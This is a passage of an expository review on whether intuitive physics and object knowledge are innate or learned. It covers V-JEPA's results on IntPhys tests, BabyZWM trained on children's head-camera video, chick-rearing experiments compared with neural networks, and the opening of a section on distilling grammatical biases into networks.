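V-JEPA scored 53.8% on the main set of videos. Its successor V-JEPA 2, trained on 22 million clips and images, scored 57.5%. Both figures come from the best of several settings. People rated each video on its own, and the majority verdict of three people was right 96.4% of the time. On the 344 videos whose answers are private, Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* lists people at 92.4% and V-JEPA 2 at 56.4%. Bordes and colleagues also tested language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 55.6%, but those models are too old to indicate what current ones can do.

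People had found the original IntPhys harder. Volunteers recruited online chose wrongly in 12.5% to 30% of its pairs, depending on the property, while V-JEPA was wrong in fewer than 1%. Yet V-JEPA did little better than chance on the later test, which people find easy. The two groups of people followed different procedures, and a majority vote removes individual mistakes, but the reversal suggests that V-JEPA relied on something in the original IntPhys videos other than what people use.

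An object that jumps from one place to another breaks the laws of physics, but it also produces patterns of movement that ordinary videos rarely contain. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, investigated whether V-JEPA's surprise at such events could come from the unusual movement alone. They mirrored videos, turned them upside down or ran them backwards, all of which preserve the overall statistics of movement. Mirrored events are still possible, but upside-down and backward events often are not. With the GRASP videos, V-JEPA's surprise correctly rose for the upside-down and backward versions but not for the mirrored ones. With IntPhys, it rose only for the mirrored ones. V-JEPA's near-perfect score on IntPhys is therefore weaker evidence of physical knowledge than its lower score on GRASP.

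### What prediction error measures

Psychologists cannot be sure that an infant's long look means surprise, and a model's prediction error is similarly ambiguous. The error can be large because an event is impossible or because it is hard to predict for some other reason.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, used a falling ball to separate the effect of movement on prediction error from the effect of physical impossibility. In half of their simulated videos the ball drops towards a solid platform, and in the other half it drops towards a gap. In each case it either stops at the height of the platform or falls past it. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, even when there was a platform to stop it. Its error followed the ball's movement regardless of whether the platform was there. This pattern would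 produce chance performance on IntPhys 2, where each movement is possible in one scene and impossible in another. When Hristov and colleagues set a single error cut-off for calling a video impossible, it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform.

The error can also be high in the wrong part of the picture. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation becomes visible in the videos DeepMind made for PLATO, then compared the error there with the average error over the whole scene. For one V-JEPA model, early in its training, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. In 24 pairs, the model was right only when measured at the marked place, because averaging over the whole scene hid its correct response. In the other 19, it was right only when measured by the average,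 because of differences elsewhere in the scene that were unrelated to the violation.

If prediction error is such a poor measure, a network might encode more about physics than its score shows. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the output of each layer of V-JEPA 2 to distinguish possible from impossible events, using labelled IntPhys videos. About a third of the way through the network, the classifiers' accuracy jumped from near 50% to between 85% and 95%. The largest version of VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, even though its prediction error had barely distinguished possible from impossible videos. Unlike ADEPT's physics engine, V-JEPA 2 had no separate record for each object, and the numbers that encoded the direction of movement were almost entirely different from those that distinguished possible from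 impossible events.

Classifiers score much lower on IntPhys 2, the harder test. Hristov and colleagues reached 57.9% with a classifier trained on V-JEPA 2, and *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports between roughly 55% and 68% for several kinds of video network, including some that generate video. A better measure alone would therefore not bring V-JEPA 2 close to human performance. On current evidence, networks of this kind learn some regularities that hold for objects in simple scenes, but not a general understanding of permanence or solidity.

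### Video from children's head cameras

Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA on videos that adults filmed and edited for other adults, and suggested training it on video of what infants see. Two collections of recordings from head-mounted cameras make this possible. SAYCam has 472 hours from three children between 6 and 32 months old, who wore the camera for about two hours a week. BabyView has 868 hours, most of them from 34 children aged about five months to three years, and the rest from a preschool.

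In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, a set of head-camera videos from young children, and tested it on IntPhys 2. It scored 50%, which is chance. They concluded that realistic visual experience may not be enough for present designs, and that a learner may also need information about its own movements and actions. The head camera does not record what a child intends to do or what the child feels when pushing a cup.

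This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment gives it little support. In the same comparison, V-JEPA 2 scored only 52% after training on a collection of more than 1.7 million hours, and the version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. If every model is close to chance, the test cannot show whether one kind of experience is better than another. The SAYCam model had also trained very little. From the file that Su and colleagues released, Xu and Cai worked out that the model had processed about 467,000 clips, or 260 hours of video, less than one pass through the recordings. The original V-JEPA had processed about 600 times as many clips.

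Xu and Cai trained their own V-JEPA on BabyView for longer, about 1,500 hours in total. It scored about 50% on PLATO's videos and in the mid-fifties on the original IntPhys. It too had seen roughly a hundredth as many clips as the original V-JEPA, so its low scores might be due to the child's-view video, the shorter training or the smaller network.

Other researchers are adding sound to video. Infants relate sounds to the events that cause them, and *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) introduces IntPhys-X, a test with pairs of videos that a model can judge only by using both sight and sound. A group at Stanford University still used silent video but changed what the network predicts and how researchers get answers from it.

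### A lopsided mask

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes the zero-shot world model, which learns from pairs of video frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. "Zero-shot" means that the model performs a task without training or examples for that task. The network is a vision transformer that divides each frame into 1,024 patches. It receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches of the second, and predicts the pixels in the remaining patches. Training lowers the average squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels.

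Suppose a hand slides a red cup to the right. The first frame shows what the cup, the hand and the table look like, but not where they will go. The few visible patches of the second frame don't show a whole cup, but a piece of red rim in a new position indicates how far the cup has moved. To fill in the rest, the network has to take the appearance of things from the first frame and their movement from the patches. Nobody tells it to separate the two, but doing so is the best way to lower the error because the mask hides most of the second frame and none of the first.

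A few patches carry most of the information about movement. On 100 test clips, revealing about 10 of the 1,024 patches reduced the error on the hidden part by 65%, compared with revealing none. Revealing 10% of the patches reduced it by about 90%. This also makes the patches useful after training, because moving a single patch shows what the network predicts will move with it.

### Finding an object by moving one patch

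V-JEPA's only output in these tests was the size of its error. Aw and colleagues instead ask for specific facts about a scene, such as how far away something is, with short programs that all have the same three steps. If x is the input and Ψ the trained network, then

x′ = perturb(x)

difference = compare(Ψ(x), Ψ(x′))

answer = aggregate(difference)

The simplest program tracks a point from one frame to the next. It paints a small white dot on the point in the first frame, runs the network with and without the dot, and finds where the two predictions of the second frame differ most, which is where the point has moved. A second program tracks points between the images from a left and a right camera, which stand in for two eyes. It judges depth from how far each point shifts, since nearer points shift more.

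Outlining an object builds on the same tracking program. Take a photograph of a cup on a table, in which nothing moves:

1. **Perturb.** Use the photograph as the first frame. In the second, reveal one patch of the cup, shifted by about 30 pixels, and small blocks at the corners of the picture, left where they were. Hide everything else.
2. **Predict.** The network fills in the hidden part. In its training videos, the parts of a cup moved together, so it draws the whole cup in the new position. The unmoved corners show that the camera has stayed still, so it leaves the table alone.
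3. **Compare.** The tracking program measures how far each part of the picture has moved between the photograph and the prediction.
4. **Aggregate.** Everything that moved further than a set threshold counts as part of the cup. The program repeats the procedure for eight directions and combines the results.

Like newborns, this program groups parts that move together. It also works on a still picture, because it makes the network supply the movement.

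### Results from many children and from one

Aw and colleagues trained the model on BabyView and called the result BabyZWM. The table compares its smaller version (170 million weights) with three other systems: the same network trained on about 7,000 hours of varied video, a V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView, and the best specialised system trained with labels. V-JEPA 2 does not generate images, so the researchers obtained its answers by matching the patches with the most similar representations.

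| Task | BabyZWM | Same network, varied video | V-JEPA 2 on BabyView | Best system trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking points between two frames | 62% | 71% | 22% | 63% |
| Judging which of two points is farther away | 94% | 98% | 68% | 100% |
| Outlining objects (overlap) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Overlap is the area that the predicted and correct outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. Two outlines of 100 patches each that share 67 have an overlap of 67/133, or 0.50, so BabyZWM's typical outline is in the right place but far from exact.

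BabyZWM comes close to the specialised systems without any labels, which is impressive for 868 hours of a child's shaky, repetitive video. However, some of the comparisons give it an advantage. The best tracker normally follows points through a whole video, and it reaches 75% when allowed to do so. In the depth test, BabyZWM sees two images, while several of the systems it beats see only one.

The physics test uses 100 pairs of photographs in which a hand moves one or two objects on a table. Some pairs test whether an object moves as a whole, what happens to a stack when someone moves the top or bottom object, and whether one object pushes another. Others test whether an object stays still if nothing touches it. The network sees the first photograph, a patch that shows where the hand ends up and some patches of unmoved background, and predicts the second photograph. The prediction counts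 as correct if it is closer to the real second photograph than to the first. A larger BabyZWM, with a billion weights, was correct for 95% or 99% of the pairs, depending on how the researchers measured closeness.

That standard is easy to meet, since a roughly correct movement is enough. A finer measure, the share of the change that the network predicted, was 93% for objects that move as a whole but only 74% to 79% for the stacks. The standard V-JEPA 2 also did well, with 96% correct, but the version trained on BabyView got only 37%. This is better evidence that V-JEPA's method learns poorly from children's video than the SAYCam result is, because the standard V-JEPA 2 can pass this test. Other training settings might still have helped.

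Aw and colleagues then trained the model on only the 132 hours recorded by one child between the ages of 9 and 30 months. On most tasks it did about as well as when trained on recordings from all the children. By their count, a full training run covers about 950 hours, so the model went over this child's recordings about seven times, compared with 2,000 times for V-JEPA and its 128 hours of tutorials. Another version performed similarly after seeing the child's recordings only once, in the order they were made, with the clips of each day shuffled. Networks often lose earlier skills when their training data arrive in order, so this result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use them as models of children.

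Depth perception reached most of its final level after 5% of training, physical prediction after 9%, point tracking after 17% and object outlining only after about 70%. Researchers could eventually compare these figures with the ages at which children acquire the same abilities, but the tests differ so much in difficulty that the order in which the abilities appeared may not mean anything yet.

### The mask and the readout tested separately

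BabyZWM differs from earlier networks in both its mask and its readout, so either could explain the results. Aw and colleagues varied the two independently, using the same network and videos. In the table, "matching" is the method they used for V-JEPA 2, and "perturbing" is their own.

| Hidden during training | Tracking, matching | Tracking, perturbing | Depth, matching | Depth, perturbing | Objects, matching | Objects, perturbing |
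|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of first frame, 90% of second | 0.53 | 0.62 | 87% | 94% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 45% of each frame | 0.13 | 0.48 | 54% | 74% | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 90% of each frame | 0.34 | 0.54 | 70% | 72% | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The middle row is the fairest test of the mask, because hiding 45% of each frame leaves the same number of patches visible as the lopsided mask does but spreads them evenly between the two frames. The scores fall on every task with either readout, so the lopsided mask improves both what the network learns and how easily the perturbing method can extract it. A network that sees part of both frames can often fill a gap from its surroundings, without working out what has moved where.

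In the last row, however, the network with 90% of both frames hidden outlined objects almost as well as the standard one (0.48 against 0.50), as long as the researchers used the perturbing method. For outlining objects, then, hiding most of the second frame mattered much more than whether the mask was lopsided. The lopsided mask did make a large difference to depth, which depends on finding the same point in two images.

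Perturbing scored higher than matching in every row and for every task. Judged by matching scores alone, BabyZWM would have seemed worse at outlining objects than DINOv3, a network trained on single images, which scored 0.48 by matching. The conclusion depended on the method used to measure the ability, as it did when Piaget and Baillargeon studied infants.

### Architectural nativism and its limits

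Aw and colleagues call their position a form of "architectural nativism", a term from *Rethinking Innateness*, a 1996 book by Jeffrey Elman and others. On this view, a learner starts with an architecture, a way of learning and, in Aw and colleagues' version, a set of readout programs. Experience supplies all the content. They place their position between Sutton's bitter lesson and the claim that children need strong innate expectations. They argue that scale is enough when data are unlimited, but that a child's experience is limited and built-in structure compensates for this. They suggest that evolution could have wired the readout programs into the brain, because they are short enough for genes to encode. If so, their results challenge nativists who think that infants inherit extensive knowledge of objects.

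The strength of the challenge depends on what the programs contain. People wrote a separate one by hand for each task. The program that outlines objects has a built-in definition of an object as whatever moves together when one part of it moves, which is close to the cohesion that Spelke includes in the object system. The program also assumes that the camera is still, and it fixes how far to move the patch and how much movement counts. A nativist could fairly say that the designers moved core knowledge from the network into the readout.

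A good reply is that the program finds nothing until the network has learned how things move, so it does not meet Spelke's working definition of an innate system, which must function on an infant's first informative encounters with objects. The program specifies how to look for an object and leaves all the facts about real objects to experience. Aw and colleagues also point out that every way of getting an answer from a network, including the matching method, involves instructions of some kind. They have not shown that a learner could do without such instructions or acquire them for itself, and they mention learned readouts as future work. Until someone builds these, the model supports the claim that a child could learn about objects with a small amount of innate help, but not the claim that this help could be free of any idea of what an object is.

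A second limit is that the model's physics test leaves out object permanence, the subject of the drawbridge experiment and of most of the tests that V-JEPA took. Aw and colleagues considered including it but decided that it mainly tests memory, so a failure would be hard to interpret. Their network receives two frames less than half a second apart and could not remember a box behind a screen. It also makes a single prediction, which becomes blurred when several outcomes are possible. The researchers plan a version that takes in more frames and predicts a range of outcomes.

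PLATO learned that hidden objects persist, but it was given perfect outlines of the objects. BabyZWM learned to outline objects roughly, but no one has shown that it expects them to persist when hidden. A model that learned both from a child's video would challenge nativists much more than either of these does.

Even that model would have had some help from the child who wore the camera. The youngest children in BabyView were about five months old, roughly the age of the infants in the first drawbridge experiment. The single child was at least nine months old. Children of that age turn towards objects, pick them up and bring them close to their faces, so the recordings come from learners who already know a lot about what is worth looking at.

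## Chicks and neural networks raised in the same surroundings

Controlled rearing is impossible with children, but it works well with chicks because they can hatch in the dark, walk on their first day, and don't need a parent to feed them. An experimenter can choose the first object a chick sees and show the chick nothing else for a week. If an animal learns faster than a neural network, it may be a better learner or it may have had better data. Justin Wood and his colleagues at Indiana University have raised chicks and networks in the same surroundings, which removes much of the difference in data and makes the comparison unusually fair.

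### One object for a week

The experiments depend on imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to something it sees soon after hatching, normally its mother, and follows it. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, explains that this happens during a sensitive period in the first days of life and that almost any conspicuous object can trigger it. Fifteen minutes with a rotating, lit-up red box can produce a preference that lasts at least two days. Given two objects, an imprinted chick usually walks to the familiar one, so the time it spends near each shows whether it can tell them apart. Chicks also go through a stage of preferring objects slightly different from the familiar one, which could make this measure misleading, but the stage passes with longer exposure.

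In an experiment published in 2013, Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and, wearing night-vision goggles, moved each to its own white chamber, 66 centimetres long and 42 wide, with a screen on each of two opposite walls. For the first week, the only object in the chamber was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, for 20 minutes in every hour, one screen showed the familiar object and the other showed an unfamiliar one. The familiar object appeared from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new to the chick.

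Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* that 87% of the chicks they analysed reliably recognised their object across these views. The chicks could not have done this by matching images, because on most trials the unfamiliar object was closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had watched all week. Wood concluded in 2013 that newborn brains come equipped to recognise objects from any angle.

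### A digital twin of the chamber

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested that conclusion by training neural networks on images like those the chicks saw. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, which they call the digital twin method. A virtual chick walked between random spots with its eyes on the object, turning and tilting its head at each stop. A camera on its head recorded 10,000 small images for each of the four versions of the first week (two objects, each seen from the front or the side). The networks started with random weights and learned from these images without labels.

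Five ways of training a convolutional network gave average scores between 68.5% and 82.6% on the chicks' task, where guessing gives 50%. All five worked on single images. Pandey and colleagues then tried a method closer to what an animal could use, in which the only teaching signal is time. The network learns to give similar descriptions to images that occur within about 300 milliseconds of each other and different descriptions to images that do not. Leaving out a scaling constant, training lowers

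error = −log (e^s⁺ / Σ e^s)

where s⁺ is the similarity between an image and its neighbour in time, and the sum runs over that neighbour and a batch of other images. Suppose the neighbour has a similarity of 0.8 and two other images have 0.2 and 0. The fraction is then 0.50 and the error 0.69. If training raises the first figure to 0.9 and lowers the other two to −0.5, the error falls to 0.40. An object seen from the front looks much the same a moment later, when it has turned by a few degrees, and much the same again a moment after that. A chain of such small steps can link views that have few pixels in common.

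With this method, a small convolutional network of four layers improved from 52.5% accuracy, close to chance, to 77.2%. Vision transformers, which lack convolution's assumptions about space, also reached the chicks' level. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, an earlier paper from the same research programme, had already concluded that they are not. The networks also did well and badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks. Across the 12 viewpoint ranges, all but the smallest transformer resembled the average chick about as closely as individual chicks did.

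Wood, a co-author of the 2024 study, withdrew his earlier conclusion. He and his colleagues now argue that chicks inherit a general ability to learn from the order of events, and that this is enough for recognising objects from new angles. This ability is still innate structure, since a learner that treats successive images as views of the same thing is assuming that the world changes slowly. But the assumption applies to everything the learner sees, including walls, rather than to objects specifically, and empiricists have always allowed for this kind of innateness.

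### Help that the chicks did not have

Chicks show what they have learned by walking, which the networks in the 2024 study could not do, so the researchers added a simple classifier to each network and trained it, with labels, to tell the two objects apart. In the standard test, the classifier was trained on 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and tested on the twelfth. It had therefore seen far more of both objects than any chick had at the start of testing. Training the classifier on a single range, which is closer to the chicks' situation, lowered the scores but left them well above chance.

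The same classifier also worked on untrained networks. With random weights, a 10-layer convolutional network scored 60.1% and a 34-layer one scored 76.1%, so the weakest of the five trained results falls within the untrained range. Convolution and the labelled classifier account for much of these scores. The clearest evidence of learning comes from small networks, which had less built-in structure. The best training method raised the 10-layer network's score by 28.8 percentage points, to 88.9%, and the 34-layer network's by only 4.2.

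Pandey and colleagues addressed the objection about labels with a test that used none. They trained a second network to redraw images from the first network's descriptions, using only the images from the first week, and measured how badly it redrew each object at test. Errors were reliably larger for the unfamiliar object with the convolutional network and with three of the four transformers. But the gap was small. Their statistics imply a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation for the convolutional network, so many images of the familiar object must have come out worse than images of the unfamiliar one. The networks did learn something about their object without labels, but the result is much more modest than the headline scores.

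The networks received less visual data than a chick gets in a week. At ten images a second, the rate Pandey and colleagues use for a rough comparison, 10,000 images are 17 minutes of looking, while a chick that sleeps half the time sees about three million in a week. Even with each network going over its images 100 times, the total was only a million presentations. However, the images were unusually good, because the virtual chick was programmed to visit the whole chamber and keep its gaze on the object as it walked, whereas a real chick has to find the object worth looking at.

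### From colour to shape

Chicks raised with a single object also learn about shape more generally, which seems harder to explain by experience than the fairly narrow skill of recognising that object. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) tested whether transformers could do the same. They copied a chamber in which the only object had two faces, each with its own shape and colour, and trained transformers on 80,000 images of the copy with the time-based method. They then showed the networks 16 objects, combining four shapes with four colours, and measured how similar the networks' descriptions of them were.

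The shape score is the average similarity between objects of the same shape, and the colour score is the average similarity between objects of the same colour. Both have a maximum of 1. The table gives the scores for a medium-sized transformer and for a convolutional network with the same training objective. In the last three rows, the virtual chick jumped from place to place instead of walking.

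| What the network saw | Transformer, shape | Transformer, colour | Convolutional, shape | Convolutional, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Free exploration | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| The same images in random order | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| No head movements | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Jumps all over the chamber | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
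| Jumps nearer and farther only | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Jumps from side to side only | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

After free exploration, the transformer had switched from grouping objects by colour to grouping them by shape, although it had seen only one object. The smallest transformer, with a single layer, did not make the switch. The larger ones did not switch reliably when the researchers restricted how the virtual chick moved. In those conditions, the medium-sized network stopped relying on colour but did not start grouping by shape. Chance also affected the results. One smaller transformer learned to group by shape from side-to-side jumps alone, but when the researchers trained ten more copies of it in that condition, only four succeeded. Nine out of ten succeeded after free exploration.

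The failure with shuffled images is unsurprising, because a network whose objective relies on consecutive images can't learn anything useful from them when their order is random. But it does match the behaviour of chicks, which also fail at simple colour and shape recognition if their first object moves in jumps instead of smoothly.

The convolutional network needed much less variety. Its built-in assumptions about space made up for a lack of head movements and walks, much as they made up for a lack of photographs in the early comparisons with vision transformers. This helps engineers, but it may make the network a worse model of a chick. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* reports that chicks and transformers failed to learn object recognition when the first object they saw was a line drawing, while convolutional networks succeeded. If the result holds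 up, chicks lack some of the structure that convolution provides, or use it differently.

### The part played by colour changes

Image augmentation also contributed to the switch to shape. During training, software blurred, cropped or mirrored the images, turned some of them grey and randomly shifted the colours of most. This is routine in computer vision, but it can build knowledge into a network.

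Pandey and colleagues tested each alteration separately, using video from cameras worn by adults. With no alterations at all, the medium-sized transformer ended up with a shape score of 0.05 and a colour score of 0.92, so training had not moved it towards shape at all. Blurring, cropping and mirroring made almost no difference. Turning some images grey was enough by itself to reverse the scores, to 0.79 and 0.16, and so was shifting the colours. A network that must give a red cup and a grey copy of it similar descriptions can hardly rely on colour. The programmers had in effect told it that colour does not matter. (The time-based networks in the 2024 study used no alterations, but the two objects in that task had the same colour.)

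The researchers suggest that the structure of the eye may favour shape over colour. In people, the cells that detect colour are concentrated in a small central area, and most of the retina detects mainly shades of grey. The researchers passed the adults' video through a simple artificial retina, with a colour patch 15 pixels across in an image of 320 by 320. The same transformer then scored 0.61 for shape and 0.35 for colour. When the patch was twice as wide, colour again scored higher than shape, by 0.72 to 0.26. A more realistic retina, which used a separate network to find whatever was moving most and point the centre of the eye at it, gave mixed results. With this retina, a smaller transformer grouped everyday objects by shape, but shape and colour tied at 0.44 on the objects from the chick experiment.

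These results make it plausible that evolution could favour shape by building a certain kind of eye, without putting any knowledge of shape into the brain. They explain chicks less well, because the retinas imitate human eyes and the simple ones worked on human video. So far, the transformers that learned shape in the chick's chamber had help from the programmers.

### Agents that have to act

Unlike passive networks, a chick must also act on what it sees. Pak and colleagues put networks in control of virtual chicks and raised them in the simulated chamber. They called this a newborn embodied Turing test, which a machine passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the animal's. Each agent had one of three kinds of built-in curiosity, which rewarded it for seeing something new but not for finding the object. All the real chicks imprinted, but only 37% of the 312 agents came to prefer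 the object to a blank screen. Only 5% recognised it across new views, and 21% reliably preferred the wrong object, which looked more like the pictures they had trained on.

Passive convolutional networks had extracted enough information from the same surroundings for a trained classifier to do this task. So the agents may have had trouble using what they saw, or their reward may have been wrong for the task, since rewarding novelty seems a poor way to make an agent stay with what is familiar.

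In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) gave their agents a more suitable goal and a harder task. They copied an experiment in which 35 chicks spent five days with one object turning in front of one background picture. The chicks had never seen either without the other, so simple association would have linked the two. When the object later appeared in front of other backgrounds, the chicks still recognised it.

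At every step, the agents received a reward equal to the fraction of their view that the object filled. Nearly all of them learned to approach the object, but none learned to recognise it independently of the background. Larger networks, added memory, ten times as much training, and artificial eyes that responded only to change did not solve the problem. Garimella and colleagues also tried networks already trained on huge collections of images, including Segment Anything, which was built to outline objects. Parts of these networks separated the object from the background, but the agents still used both.

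This is the strongest evidence in the chicks' favour, but the reward may explain some of it. During training, an agent received the same reward for heading towards the background picture as for heading towards the object. Neither its experience nor its goal favoured one over the other, so only a bias could have made it prefer the object. Chicks evidently have such a bias, and the researchers suspect that it concerns movement, because the object turned while the background stayed still. The eyes that responded to change were meant to supply this bias, but they pick out a moving object only when the viewer keeps still, and these agents walked about.

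A readiness to treat whatever moves together as one thing is more specific than learning from time but less specific than a full concept of an object. BabyZWM's outlining program contained much the same rule. Nobody seems to have given this rule to an agent in the chick's chamber, which would be an obvious next test.

### Object permanence against the evidence

In all these experiments, what the chicks saw was consistent with how objects really behave. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a world where objects behaved in ways that real objects do not.

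They began with eight chicks that spent their first four days with an object that never went behind anything, so the chicks had not seen one object hide another before the tests. In the tests, the object moved behind one of two screens and stayed there for two minutes. In a harder version, a screen slid across to cover the object and carried it back to the side. All eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the correct screen in the simple version, and seven did in the harder one.

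Another eight chicks grew up watching the object go behind a screen and reappear thousands of times. For four of them it always came back from behind the same screen, and for the other four from behind the opposite one, with no visible way of getting there. The two patterns were equally predictable. In the test, the object went behind a screen and did not return, and all eight chicks waited by the screen where it had disappeared.

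Bayes' rule shows how strange this is for a learner that is open to evidence. Suppose a chick starts out believing, at odds of a million to one, that hidden objects stay where they are, and that each reappearance on the wrong side is 99 times more probable if hidden objects swap sides. Three such events bring the odds to about even, and a fourth brings them to about 96 to 1 in favour of swapping. These chicks saw thousands of such events, yet they behaved as if swapping had a prior of zero, or as if this part of the brain had stopped learning. A network that learns only by predicting what comes next, as PLATO did, should learn the swap easily.

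These results call for caution because four chicks per world is a very small sample, although each chick completed more than a thousand trials and their results all agreed. A chick might also simply go to where it last saw its object, which would not require any belief about hidden things. The sliding screen test counts against this explanation, since the object disappeared in the middle and the chicks looked for it at the side, but they could have been following the screen. The researchers also did not use the sliding screen with the chicks from the unnatural world.

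Even so, this is the best evidence here for the nativist view. The expectation meets Spelke's working definition of an innate system because it is about objects, works the first time a chick sees something hidden, and persists despite contrary experience. It may still come from a kind of learning. Wood and colleagues point out that before birth or hatching, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina in compact patches that move along unbroken paths, much as objects do. A brain that adapted to these waves during a brief critical period could start life expecting objects to persist. They suggest that AI designers could copy this with a "prenatal" stage of training on artificial waves. Experience after hatching also matters, because chicks raised with an object that visibly jumps about are later worse at finding hidden objects.

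### Preferences before any experience

In *Predisposed and learned preferences for multipoint visual statistics* (2026), Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues took chicks that had seen nothing before, straight from a dark incubator, and let them choose between random black and white dots and patterns with some regularity. They tested 671 chicks across all their experiments and analysed the 529 that made a choice. The chicks responded to horizontal lines from the start and to rectangular patterns after about five minutes, but showed no preference for or against L-shaped corners. Adult humans and rats are also best at detecting lines and worst at corners. In photographs of natural scenes, the regularity that produces lines varies most from place to place, and the one that produces corners varies least. The researchers infer that evolution has tuned the visual system to pick up what is most informative.

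That would be very general innate knowledge, about the statistics of images rather than any particular kind of thing. But the match is loose, because females at first preferred the horizontal lines while males preferred the random dots. Diagonal lines, which have the same kind of regularity, attracted neither sex. Chicks that show no preference may also still see the difference. In a second experiment, females that had spent a day with random dots clearly preferred dots to corners, so they could tell them apart.

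Other preferences concern living things. Newly hatched chicks prefer to approach a disc moving up rather than one moving down, perhaps because only something alive is likely to rise by itself. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2026), in *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion*, recorded from 213 neurons in a higher region of the chick brain and found 40 that responded to direction, of which 31 favoured upward movement. The chicks were a week old and had some visual experience, so the recordings cannot rule out learning, although the researchers had shown them only stationary discs in training. *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain* describes an experiment in which newly hatched chicks spent more time near a video of two hens approaching each other than near one of two hens moving back to back. These results fit Spelke's proposal of inherited systems for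 agents and social beings, though preferring a certain movement or arrangement is much less than understanding agents or social beings.

Unlearned biases also differ in how easily they change. Chicks tend to start from the left when they explore a row of panels. *Numbers Driving Space* (2026) reports that chicks trained on increasing numbers of items kept this habit, while those trained on decreasing numbers lost it but did not start from the right instead. A little training weakened this bias, whereas thousands of events that contradicted object permanence left that expectation intact. "Innate" therefore covers both starting points that experience soon adjusts and expectations that it hardly changes. A designer who wants to copy a chick would have to decide which kind each built-in part should be.

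A preference for rising or approaching shapes could help a chick learn to recognize its mother without innate knowledge of what a hen is. The preference would draw the chick's gaze to her on the first day, and the chick could then learn what she looks like through imprinting. The networks in the digital twin experiments had no such preference. A programmer aimed the camera at the object or rewarded the agent for getting close to it.

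## Language: giving a network a bias towards grammar

Experiments on animals can't show what is innate in language, because only people learn a grammar. The case for innate grammar therefore rests on comparing what children hear with what they end up knowing. Researchers can also test the idea with neural networks, because they can decide exactly what text a network receives and what bias it starts with.

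### One question and two rules

English speakers turn "The girl will win" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A child who hears many such sentences could conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "will" or "can"), or to move the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results only when another auxiliary comes before the main clause's auxiliary, as in "The girl who can swim will win". Moving the main clause's auxiliary produces "Will the girl who can swim win?" Moving the first one produces "Can the girl who swim will win?", which is ungrammatical.

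Children rarely hear sentences that would decide between the rules. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite an earlier estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of those addressed to children, and found that they made up 0.22% of their own collection of text. Children still reliably learn the right rule, and it is unclear how a general learning method could do so. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, applied to grammar, is that children therefore have biases specific to language.

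In a 1987 experiment, children under about four and a half formed such questions correctly 38% of the time, and older children did so 80% of the time. Empiricists reply that children may get indirect evidence for the right rule from other kinds of sentence, and that they may need no bias beyond a general preference for simple descriptions.

### Writing the bias as a distribution over grammars

In 2022, Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi built a Bayesian learner that is biased towards simple descriptions and can learn many grammatical patterns from ten or fewer examples. It searches through symbolic rules, which makes it far too slow for a large body of real English. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) describe inductive bias distillation, their method for putting a similar bias into a network that could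 handle English.

They first wrote the bias as a probability distribution over formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule. The strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on make up the language (AB)+, which means "one or more copies of AB". English has a similar pattern in "under the vase on the table in the library", where A stands for a preposition and B for a noun phrase.

The rules combine a few building blocks, which join strings, choose between them or repeat them. Repetition can also insert each new copy inside the last, which gives AB, AABB, AAABBB. Another block, called synchrony, makes separate parts of a string match. A program assembles each rule by random choices, so short rules are more probable than long ones. If every block multiplied the probability by 1/5, a rule with three blocks would start out 125 times as probable as a rule with six.

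The researchers then sampled 25,000 languages from this distribution, which turned the bias into data that a network could train on. Their network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of earlier symbols. Its task was to predict the next symbol, and meta-learning over the 25,000 languages set its starting weights.

### One episode with (AB)+

Suppose the program has picked (AB)+, with an even chance of adding another copy each time. Half the strings are then AB, a quarter are ABAB and an eighth are ABABAB. The episode has four steps:

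1. **Copy.** The software copies the current starting weights into a temporary network.
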